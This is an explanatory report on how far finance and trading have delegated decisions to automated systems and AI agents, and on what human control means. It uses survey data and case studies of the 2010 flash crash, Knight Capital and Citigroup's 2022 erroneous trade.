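# Human control over automated decisions in finance, banking and transport: how far delegation has gone

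## What delegation, authority and control mean

Human control over automated decisions is the ability of people to direct, check and reverse what software does in their place. This software places trades, approves loans, blocks payments, flies aircraft and drives cars, and more recently includes AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Institutions began handing over such decisions long before modern machine learning, mostly to act faster and cut costs. It remains unclear how much authority people gave up along with the work, and whether they could take it back.

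Suppose a woman in a shop taps her card to pay £60 for shoes. The request goes to the bank that issued the card, where a fraud model scores how closely it resembles past thefts. The score is above the bank's threshold, so the terminal refuses the payment in under a second. No person looked at the payment, so who decided to refuse it? The model produced the score, but an analyst chose the threshold, a risk committee accepted that a certain share of honest customers would be refused, and an outside company may have built the model.

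The bank's software is an automated decision system because its output decides, or largely decides, what happens next in a particular case. A fixed rule that blocks every payment above £5,000 is also such a system, even though it doesn't learn from data. Delegation means letting a system make a class of decisions that staff would otherwise make. When the bank installed the software, it delegated decisions about millions of payments at once, without considering the payment for the shoes individually.

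Authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions. A manager who has the right but lacks the information will often go along with a subordinate who has it. Formal authority is what the rules assign, and effective authority belongs to whoever or whatever settles the outcome. When a bank uses a fraud model to screen payments, the bank holds formal authority over each payment. Effective authority over a single case lies in the model's output, while the people who set the threshold have effective authority over the whole class of cases. The analogy is limited because Aghion and Tirole's subordinates have interests of their own, which a fraud score does not. It still explains how effective authority can move without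 any change in the rules, as when a loan officer with the formal power to decide signs every recommendation unread.

An AI agent, as the term is now used, pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own tools and actions. The fraud model scores one payment and stops, so it is not an agent in this sense. But the term is often used loosely. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, the UK's conduct regulator for finance), notes that the label "agentic" now covers older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents more broadly, as software systems that contain at least one AI model and take actions within an environment. A model that blocks payments might count as an agent under that definition.

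Feng and colleagues draw a more useful distinction here, between agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and it grows with the tools a system can use. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the system to operate without its user's involvement. A program that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A well-equipped assistant that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy. The fraud model resembles the calculation program, so a count of AI agents can miss it.

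### Five conditions of control

In this report, control means the ability to set a system's aims and limits, see what it does, intervene in time, undo its effects and withdraw the delegation. This working definition fits a trading desk, a loan department and a cockpit. It has no legal standing, and other writers divide the subject differently.

In the shop, the bank has the five abilities to different degrees. It set aims and limits before the woman arrived, when it chose what the model should predict, where the threshold lies and which payments skip the check. It can see the refusal, at least in a log, but the log entry does not explain the score. The bank cannot intervene in this payment in time, because the terminal responds before any employee could read the request, but it can intervene in the class of payments. A manager who notices a surge of complaints at noon can raise the threshold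 by one o'clock. The bank can partly undo the refusal by allowing a second attempt, which is enough for someone buying shoes but would not help someone who needed a ticket for the last train. To withdraw the delegation, the bank would have to switch the model off and return to fixed rules or human checks, which it can do only if it still has the rules or the staff.

A bank can thus have firm control over a class of decisions without controlling any individual decision in it. When systems act too fast for people to intervene, people have to set limits in advance. A gap in one of the five abilities makes the other four more important.

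The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which analyses a phrase taken from the debate over autonomous weapons. Their test has two requirements. Under "tracking", the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

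In the shoes example, tracking depends on whether the score responds to things that ought to matter, such as signs of theft, or to something that ought not to, such as the customer's neighbourhood. Tracing depends on whether anybody at the bank or its supplier understands the model well enough to answer for it. Firms may not always have such a person. In the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 46 per cent of those using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, while 34 per cent reported a complete one. The firms answered as organisations, so the figures are weak evidence at best about any one responsible person's understanding.

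The two approaches can give different results for the same system. A fraud model might respond to all the right reasons and have a well-informed executive ready to answer for it, yet nobody may be able to stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect. That model would meet the philosophers' test but fail the condition of timely intervention. A bank might also keep logs, limits and a working off switch around a model that tracks the wrong things, in which case it would have practical control but use it badly. Tracking and tracing concern whether human reasons govern the system and whether someone can answer for it, while the five conditions concern what a particular party can do about the system, so that party must be named.

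### Whose control

A woman whose card is refused at the till has little control over the decision. She may be able to set a spending cap or freeze the card in the bank's app. She sees that the payment was refused, but often not why. She can phone the bank, which may reverse the refusal, but she can't reverse it herself. She can also change banks, though the new one probably has a fraud model too.

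The operating firm, here the bank, has most of the direct means of control. The public authority has none over individual payments. It sets limits through rules that bind every bank, monitors compliance through reporting duties and inspections, and usually takes months to intervene. It is also concerned with a risk that no single bank can address. Mills argues that reliance on similar models, datasets and infrastructure could lead firms to behave in correlated ways, and that supervisors must therefore watch the system as a whole. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA said in October 2026 that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The FCA also plans a framework for finance by AI agents that will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

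Control can grow for one holder while it shrinks for another. A bank that replaces branch managers' discretion with a scoring model may gain more control over its lending, while its customers can no longer argue their case with a manager. Because "humans have lost control" is too coarse to describe that change, loss of control here means the failure of one or more of the five abilities for a stated holder: the person affected, the operating firm or the public authority.

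Loss of control also differs from accidents and misuse. An accident is a harmful outcome that nobody intended, and it can happen under good control. If the model mistakes the shoe purchase for theft, and the bank spots the pattern, compensates customers and adjusts the threshold, all five abilities have worked. A system that nobody could stop may run for years without harming anyone, but control over it has still been lost. This case is easier to overlook. Misuse depends on who holds the controls and what they use them for. If an insider exempts an accomplice's card from the fraud check, the system still does exactly what its settings require.

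A deliberate transfer of power moves control from one group of people to another. If a bank closes its modelling team and buys fraud scores from a vendor, the vendor's engineers gain much of the control the bank gives up, and the machine has no more than it had before. Firms do describe such transfers. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion, in a group co-chaired by the Bank of England and the FCA, of how little control firms may have over changes that outside vendors introduce, often at short notice. The minutes don't quantify this concern, but surveys do measure how much firms use outside suppliers. Third parties supplied a third of the use cases in the 2024 survey. In its 2026 successor, they supplied 39 per cent of reported AI systems and 53 per cent of those that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons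 From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

When control passes from a bank to a vendor, it can end up with no one. This happens if the vendor is also unable to explain a change in the scores, or cannot reverse it while hundreds of client banks depend on the service.

### Five roles for the person

A person can do the work, only watch it, or hold one of several positions in between. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales that rank these positions back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. The levels of driving automation are a well-known descendant. Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for AI agents, each named after the role that remains for the user. Mills applied the scheme to retail finance and gave an example of each role.

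| Role of the person | What the person can still do, in the scheme of Feng and colleagues | Example from Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only on request | AI summarises product terms or explains account features |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning, edits the agent's work and can take over at any time | AI compares savings products with the user's input and refinement |
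| Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the work and requests changes; may have no means of taking over | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles, such as a missing password | AI prepares an application or a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off | AI executes actions approved earlier and logs them for review |

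Comparing the table with the five conditions shows that the user loses abilities in a definite order. The user becomes less able to intervene directly between collaborator and consultant, and has to send requests instead of taking over the work. Between approver and observer, the user loses the veto over individual actions.

Sources use the word "consultant" for different divisions of authority between humans and AI. For Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. Mills's chart follows them, but his executive summary describes the same stage as one in which the AI compares options and recommends "while the human decides". In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the AI is the consultant and takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it. A bank that reports a "consultant"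 system may mean any of these.

The definitions of an observer also differ. In the academic version, the observer can give no input and has only one control, an emergency switch that stops everything. Mills's observer monitors a system that acts within limits agreed in advance, and steps in only when it moves outside them. The difference is large in practice, because preset limits are often the only protection that works at machine speed. Below, "observer" has Mills's meaning, and an "approver" is a person whose consent the system needs before its action takes effect.

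Feng and colleagues argue mainly that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple tasks. Morris and colleagues tie the two more closely and expect higher levels of autonomy as general capability advances. Both claims have some merit. The fraud model supports the first, since it can do only one thing and acts without anybody's approval. Yet Feng and colleagues concede that capability influences autonomy, and commercial pressure also links the two, because a human check looks more like an expense as a system performs better.

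The approver role also guarantees little by itself. Feng and colleagues note that disengaged users may approve without care. They also point out that if a user can let an agent generate revenue with one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. Studies of human review provide direct evidence on whether approvers catch errors.

Firms and some regulators are already moving away from having a person approve every action. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that agentic AI had challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and that several participants from regulated firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to a system's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve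 each output or action. Mills expects a tiered arrangement, with more automation where a task is routine and easy to reverse, but expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

### What the surveys count

How far finance has moved along this scale depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The 2024 survey is now mainly of historical interest, but people still repeat its figures. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55 per cent of their AI use cases. They described 24 per cent of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 per cent of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making.

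The Bank of England and the FCA published a successor survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent two years before. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Among those 105 firms, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Lewis Silkin's summary adds that 2 per cent of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

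The 2 per cent figures for 2024 and 2026 do not show whether anything has changed, because they measure different things. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases and covers AI of every kind, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. If the 2026 figure is based on the 105 full responses, it represents about two firms.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026 by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52 per cent of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, which sounds far higher than either figure above. That total includes the 29 per cent that were piloting it and the 23 per cent that had gone further. The researchers surveyed 352 firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, more than half of them fintechs and over a third with fewer than 50 staff. Firms volunteered to take part and assessed themselves,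 and the researchers caution that those keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Hong Kong's regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates in July and August 2026, and found 30 per cent using agentic AI and another 25 per cent piloting it.

These results are compatible because adoption figures show whether a firm uses a technology, not how much authority the firm has given it. A firm counts towards the 52 per cent, or the 80 per cent, if it gives its programmers a coding agent and an engineer reviews every change the agent makes. A firm can be left out of both figures even if it uses a conventional model that refuses thousands of payments a day with nobody watching.

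Whether one counts use cases or decisions makes an even larger difference. An invented bank, for example, has 50 AI use cases. One screens three million card payments a day, averaging £40 each, and no person approves the result. Another assesses 200 mortgage applications a day, averaging £200,000 each, and an underwriter signs each one. The other 48 are internal tools that draft, search and summarise, and each produces 1,000 outputs a day that staff read before use.

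| Unit of count (invented bank) | Card screening, no approval | Mortgage tool, underwriter signs | 48 internal tools, staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 48 (96%) |
| Decisions or outputs per day | 3,000,000 (98.4%) | 200 (under 0.01%) | 48,000 (1.6%) |
| Money at stake per day | £120 million (75%) | £40 million (25%) | none |

Measured by a survey of use cases, this bank is 2 per cent autonomous. Measured by output, more than 98 per cent of what its AI systems produce in a day takes effect without human approval. Measured by money, the figure is 75 per cent. All three figures are correct, but none measures how serious the consequences are, since a family refused a mortgage has lost more than a shopper who has to try another card.

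The 2024 survey asked firms to rate how much each use case matters, by measures that could include the number of customers affected. They rated 62 per cent as low in materiality, 22 per cent as medium and 16 per cent as high. The headline figures do not show whether any or all of the 2 per cent of use cases that were fully autonomous were rated high. Counts of firms are also a poor guide to importance, because AI use is concentrated. Lewis Silkin notes that in the 2026 survey the top ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all reported AI systems and 62 per cent of the highly material ones. A change at a few large banks could therefore shift a great deal of authority with little effect on figures given as a percentage of respondents.

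Feng and colleagues suggest measuring the system itself. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then helps a little more in each round until the agent passes a chosen success rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to do so. The method would make claims about agents easier to compare, but it measures how little help a system needs rather than the design choice that Feng and colleagues set out to capture. For example, two banks could buy the same agent with the same score, and one could let it move customers' money while the other required it to ask first.

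## Automated trading and the time to intervene

Trading gives people less time to intervene than most other delegated decisions. An order moves the market price and other firms' software reacts to the new price, so an error can spread while the firm that made it is still looking for the source. By contrast, when a bank wrongly refuses one card payment, the refusal does not cause the next one. The best-documented trading failures, in 2010, 2012 and 2022, each lasted between a few minutes and three-quarters of an hour. People had some time to act, and official records describe in detail why they did or did not.

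### How software trades

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in a company, about a tenth of the number traded on a normal day. If the fund offered them all at once, it would run out of buyers at the current price and have to sell the rest at lower and lower prices. Its broker therefore gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to the market over several hours.

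The algorithm needs a rule for how fast to sell. One common rule follows the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value traded in a period divided by the number of shares traded. A VWAP algorithm sells more in the hours when trading is usually busy, so that the fund's average price ends up close to the market's. Another rule sells a fixed percentage of current trading volume, such as 10%. This rule adapts better to an unusual day, but a jump in volume can make it sell faster at a bad moment.

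The buyer of a child order is often an automated market maker, a program that continuously offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one. If it bids £9.99 and offers £10.01, it earns two pence on each share it buys and sells at those prices, but it loses money if the price drops after it has bought. Once it has bought 2,000 shares, it may lower its quotes to £9.97 and £9.99, which makes it more likely to sell what it holds and less likely to buy more. If its holding reaches a preset limit, or prices move too fast, it sells what it has or withdraws its quotes. This protects the firm that runs it, but if many market makers try to sell the same shares at once, they can only sell to each other.

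People still decide what a pension fund should own, how much capital a trading firm puts at risk, which strategies it runs and what limits apply. They no longer choose the time, size and price of each child order, but they often choose the execution algorithm that does. At Citigroup's London trading arm, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), traders selected the execution strategy when they entered an order.

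Trading can also count as algorithmic when a person approves every order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, sets out the boundary in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading is algorithmic if software determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, rather than only routing the order to a venue. In ESMA's view, requiring a trader to authorise each order first does not change this, because the software has still set the parameters. A program that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided the execution is not algorithmic either.

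### How much trading is algorithmic

Under such a broad definition, ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception, but gives no percentage. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) also cites firms' growing reliance on automated execution and investment decisions without quantifying it.

The published percentages are older and cover narrower categories of trading. A 2014 study by ESMA's economists examined trading in 100 European shares in May 2013. It covered only high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of automated trading, in which firms trade very often and hold positions briefly. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24 per cent of the value traded. Counting any firm that changed or cancelled its orders fast enough raised the figure to 43 per cent. By number of orders, the two methods gave higher figures, 58 and 76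 per cent, because fast traders cancel most of their orders.

In foreign exchange, a group of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms handled 10 to 20 per cent of spot trading (trades for immediate delivery). That estimate excludes the software dealers use to quote prices. None of these figures uses ESMA's current definition of algorithmic trading, which would give a much higher share, and none measures how much the software could decide on its own.

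### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered, mostly within half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

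Investors had been nervous all day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to the CFTC and SEC, the company's algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company used several algorithms and some manual trading, had taken more than five hours.

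High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and by 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Then they began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. The fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and led the fund's algorithm to sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, and ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

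The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between related products. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary, reports that the arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The E-mini dropped 5 per cent and SPY 6 per cent in four and a half minutes. Waiting orders to buy SPY fell to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of their level that morning.

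CME's executive chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), told a Senate committee that the E-mini lost 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds just before trading paused, on sales of only 1,100 contracts by several participants. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, usually a quarter of a point, briefly reached 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 CME's "stop logic" paused trading in the contract for five seconds. This mechanism is meant to interrupt chain reactions among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a stated level.

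When trading reopened, buyers returned and the price stabilised, then rose. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause and sold the rest during the recovery, finishing at about 2:51. The disruption to individual shares was worse and came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many automated firms stopped trading because they had reached their own limits, and some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that nobody expects to trade at. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

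CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the rally because it gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had a reputation to defend, but the timing supports its explanation, since selling pressure eased as soon as trading resumed. The pause was triggered automatically, under rules people at CME had set months or years earlier for what sort of price movement should stop the market and for how long.

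### The dispute over causes

Andrei Kirilenko, then the CFTC's chief economist, and three co-authors analysed transaction records from the same market in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They classed sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders, which together did roughly a third of the trading on the days before the crash. When prices fell, these accounts traded as they had before, holding small positions for short periods. The number of contracts they could hold was far smaller than the fund's order. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but had not triggered it.

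This account largely fits the regulators' but shifts the emphasis. It does not require any program to have malfunctioned. The high-frequency trading programs worked as designed, and the market had come to depend on them for amounts of liquidity that their owners had never promised to supply.

CME Group disagreed that one order could explain so much. In a letter to the SEC, it argued that its markets had "functioned properly" and put the day's volume in the main E-mini contract at 5.7 million. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of that, and just under 5 per cent of the 1.6 million traded in the hour of the crash. But total volume is a poor measure of the order's effect, because much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. FOW's net figures show that between 2:32 and 2:45, traders with a lasting reason to sell sold about 80,000 contracts, while those with a lasting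 reason to buy bought about 50,000. The fund sold 35,000, more than the difference of 30,000. Subtracting its sales does not show what would have happened without it, since others may have sold because its selling had pushed the price down, but an order of that size evidently mattered.

Other explanations also have support. In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" and pointed to bad news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the order arrived. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, both on the day of the crash and on other days. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

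The fund could have cancelled its order at any time in those 20 minutes. It had given up control mainly by choosing instructions that set no minimum price and no minimum duration. No single firm controlled the interaction between the fund's algorithm, the fast traders and the arbitrageurs. The regulators took almost five months to publish an account of what had happened.

### An order that raises its own volume

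An algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume can speed up its own selling, because its sales count towards that volume. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and an algorithm sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume. In its first minute it sells 900. If the buyers keep what they buy, the total rises to 10,900, and the algorithm sells 981 in the second minute. It soon settles at 989 a minute, so its own sales have barely changed its pace.

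Suppose the buyers are market makers who do not want to keep the contracts, and each contract changes hands five more times before somebody keeps it. The 900 sales then produce 5,400 trades in all. Total volume reaches 15,400, so the algorithm sells 1,386 in the second minute. The table shows the order over five minutes and includes a third case, in which each contract changes hands twelve more times.

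| Minute | Sold if buyers keep the contracts | Sold if each contract is resold 5 times | Sold if each contract is resold 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |

Let *B* be the other trading per minute, *p* the share of volume the algorithm aims for and *k* the number of times each contract it sells is resold. If volume settles, total volume *T* equals *B* plus the algorithm's sales and their resales, so *T* = *B* + (1 + *k*)*pT*, which gives *T* = *B* / (1 − *p*(1 + *k*)). With five resales, volume levels off at about 21,700 contracts a minute and the algorithm's sales at about 1,960, more than double the original pace. The formula has no positive solution once *p*(1 + *k*) reaches 1, which for a 9 per cent share happens at just over ten resales. Beyond that point,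 sales grow every minute until the order is complete or something stops it.

In the real market, the number of resales changed from second to second, other investors reacted to the price, and nobody has shown that the E-mini crossed the threshold in this model. But the example explains why volume was a poor guide for the algorithm. High volume normally means that many people want to trade, so a large order can be sold faster without moving the price much. On 6 May, a good part of the volume came from traders reselling contracts the algorithm had just sold. A cap of 1,000 contracts a minute, or an instruction to stop after a 2 per cent fall, would have broken the loop without anyone having to watch it.

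### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fund's algorithm followed its instructions, but the software at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, did something nobody at the firm intended. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, reconstructs the events.

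Knight sent its customers' orders to the exchanges through a router called SMARS, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. In July 2012 its technicians installed new code so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not tested the function afterwards.

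SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of them. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the morning of 1 August, internal software sent 97 e-mails to Knight staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

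When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server sent child orders without stopping because the counter no longer signaled that customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

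Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The monitoring tool displayed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and ran late when volumes were high. Knight's technicians tried to diagnose the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

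The speed of the trading helps explain the size of Knight's loss, but it is a weaker explanation for the failure to stop it. Forty-five minutes is enough time to disconnect a router if someone knows they should and has the authority. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For certain strategies of one trading group, Knight had an automatic shutdown that took effect when losses passed a limit, but it had not put one on SMARS.

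Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. Knight already had a strong financial reason to keep control of its router, but this had not prevented the failure.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, automated controls stopped part of a trader's mistaken order. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. The system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

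A pop-up window listed 711 warnings. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and traders could dismiss the soft warnings without reading them all. The trader did so. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A final window then showed the total for the remainder, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

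In the five-role scheme, the trader was an approver who could see the correct figure on the screen and veto the order. The veto had no effect because the trader could click through, and may have become used to doing so. A few lines of code that nobody could override were much more effective.

Controls in the next system blocked another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to a VWAP algorithm set to sell it over the rest of the day. As it sold, four further controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. At 9:10, fourteen minutes after placing the order, the trader noticed the error and cancelled what was left. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries. A broad index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes of the start. Citigroup lost $48 million.

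| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped before the algorithm received it | $255 billion |
| Sent to the VWAP algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm's pace limited the damage as much as the blocks did. Unlike the algorithm of 2010, it had scheduled the sales over a whole day, so a person who took 14 minutes to notice was still able to cancel more than 99 per cent of the order.

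The staff whose job was to watch for such errors did not help. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not respond to 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that orders had been suspended. According to the FCA, that team sent its first e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most useful control, a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which its equivalent desk in New York had used since 2013. The limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. When markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, Citigroup had also raised the threshold for suspending orders already trading, and it had not reviewed whether the new level was still right. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.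 The PRA said it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its poor trading controls over the previous four years, but it did not get them fixed in time.

### Pre-trade limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

These cases involve three kinds of control, which different people hold and which act at different moments.

| Control | Who holds it | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The trading firm or its broker | Rejects an order before it reaches the market | Depends on somebody having set the right limit in the right place |
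| Kill switch | The trading firm, its broker or an exchange | Cancels outstanding orders and stops new ones | Cannot reverse trades already made |
| Circuit breaker | An exchange, usually under rules that a regulator approves | Halts or restricts trading for everyone | Acts only after prices have moved |

A pre-trade control checks each order against preset rules before it reaches the market. It may reject an order that is too large, priced too far from the market or identical to one just sent, or one that would take the firm past its total credit limit. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second. Knight Capital had checks of this kind on orders entering its order router, SMARS, but the fault was inside the router, and the checks on orders leaving it were inadequate.

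The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, makes such limits compulsory. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or let customers trade through them. The SEC says these brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months earlier, confirming only that the firm had "processes" to comply. He believed that the controls did comply, but the reviews behind the certificate had never covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction.

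EU law is more detailed. Its directive on financial markets, MiFID II, and a technical standard known as RTS 6 regulate the algorithms as well as the orders. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, firms' main duties under the UK's version of the standard are to test whether an algorithm works properly with each trading venue, simulate extreme market conditions, assess their own compliance every year and keep a kill switch that can immediately withdraw all unexecuted orders. ESMA adds that a firm's systems should cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

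Compliance varies between firms. After the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which coincided with Citigroup's order, ESMA and national regulators examined how investment firms use pre-trade controls. They found in 2024 that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices differed widely and were "not always robust". In Britain, the FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most understood their obligations, but that governance, testing and deployment fell short in places.

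ESMA's briefing of February 2026 responds to these differences. ESMA (2026) describes it as non-binding, so its effect depends on how national regulators use it. Two of its points concern who holds control. Firms should retest an algorithm after any material change, including retraining a machine-learning model, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large one. A firm that rents its algorithm from a vendor must be able to suspend or terminate the trading without the vendor's consent. If regulators enforce the second point, the trading firm will keep the legal power to withdraw the delegation even where the vendor has the expertise.

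Circuit breakers protect the market from errors that firms' own limits miss. After 2010, US regulators introduced price bands for individual shares and revised the market-wide halts, which now take effect when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day. Falls of 7 per cent stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Halts give people time to think, but they can also do harm when investors need to sell.

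### Have people lost control of the markets?

This argument rests on time and complexity. Nobody can approve 1,500 executions a second or follow a 500-millisecond fall as it happens. In 2010 the fund, the market makers and the arbitrageurs could all have stayed within their own limits and still produced a result none of them wanted.

For a trading firm, limits set in advance can largely serve as a form of human control, provided they are in place and somebody keeps them up to date. Citigroup's hard blocks enforced a human decision about what the firm should never sell, and did so more reliably than the person at the keyboard. But Knight had not linked its limits to its router, and Citigroup had left one of its own out of date for two years. Both firms kept formal authority over their systems throughout, but for some minutes they lacked effective authority because of organisational failures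 that predated the errors by years.

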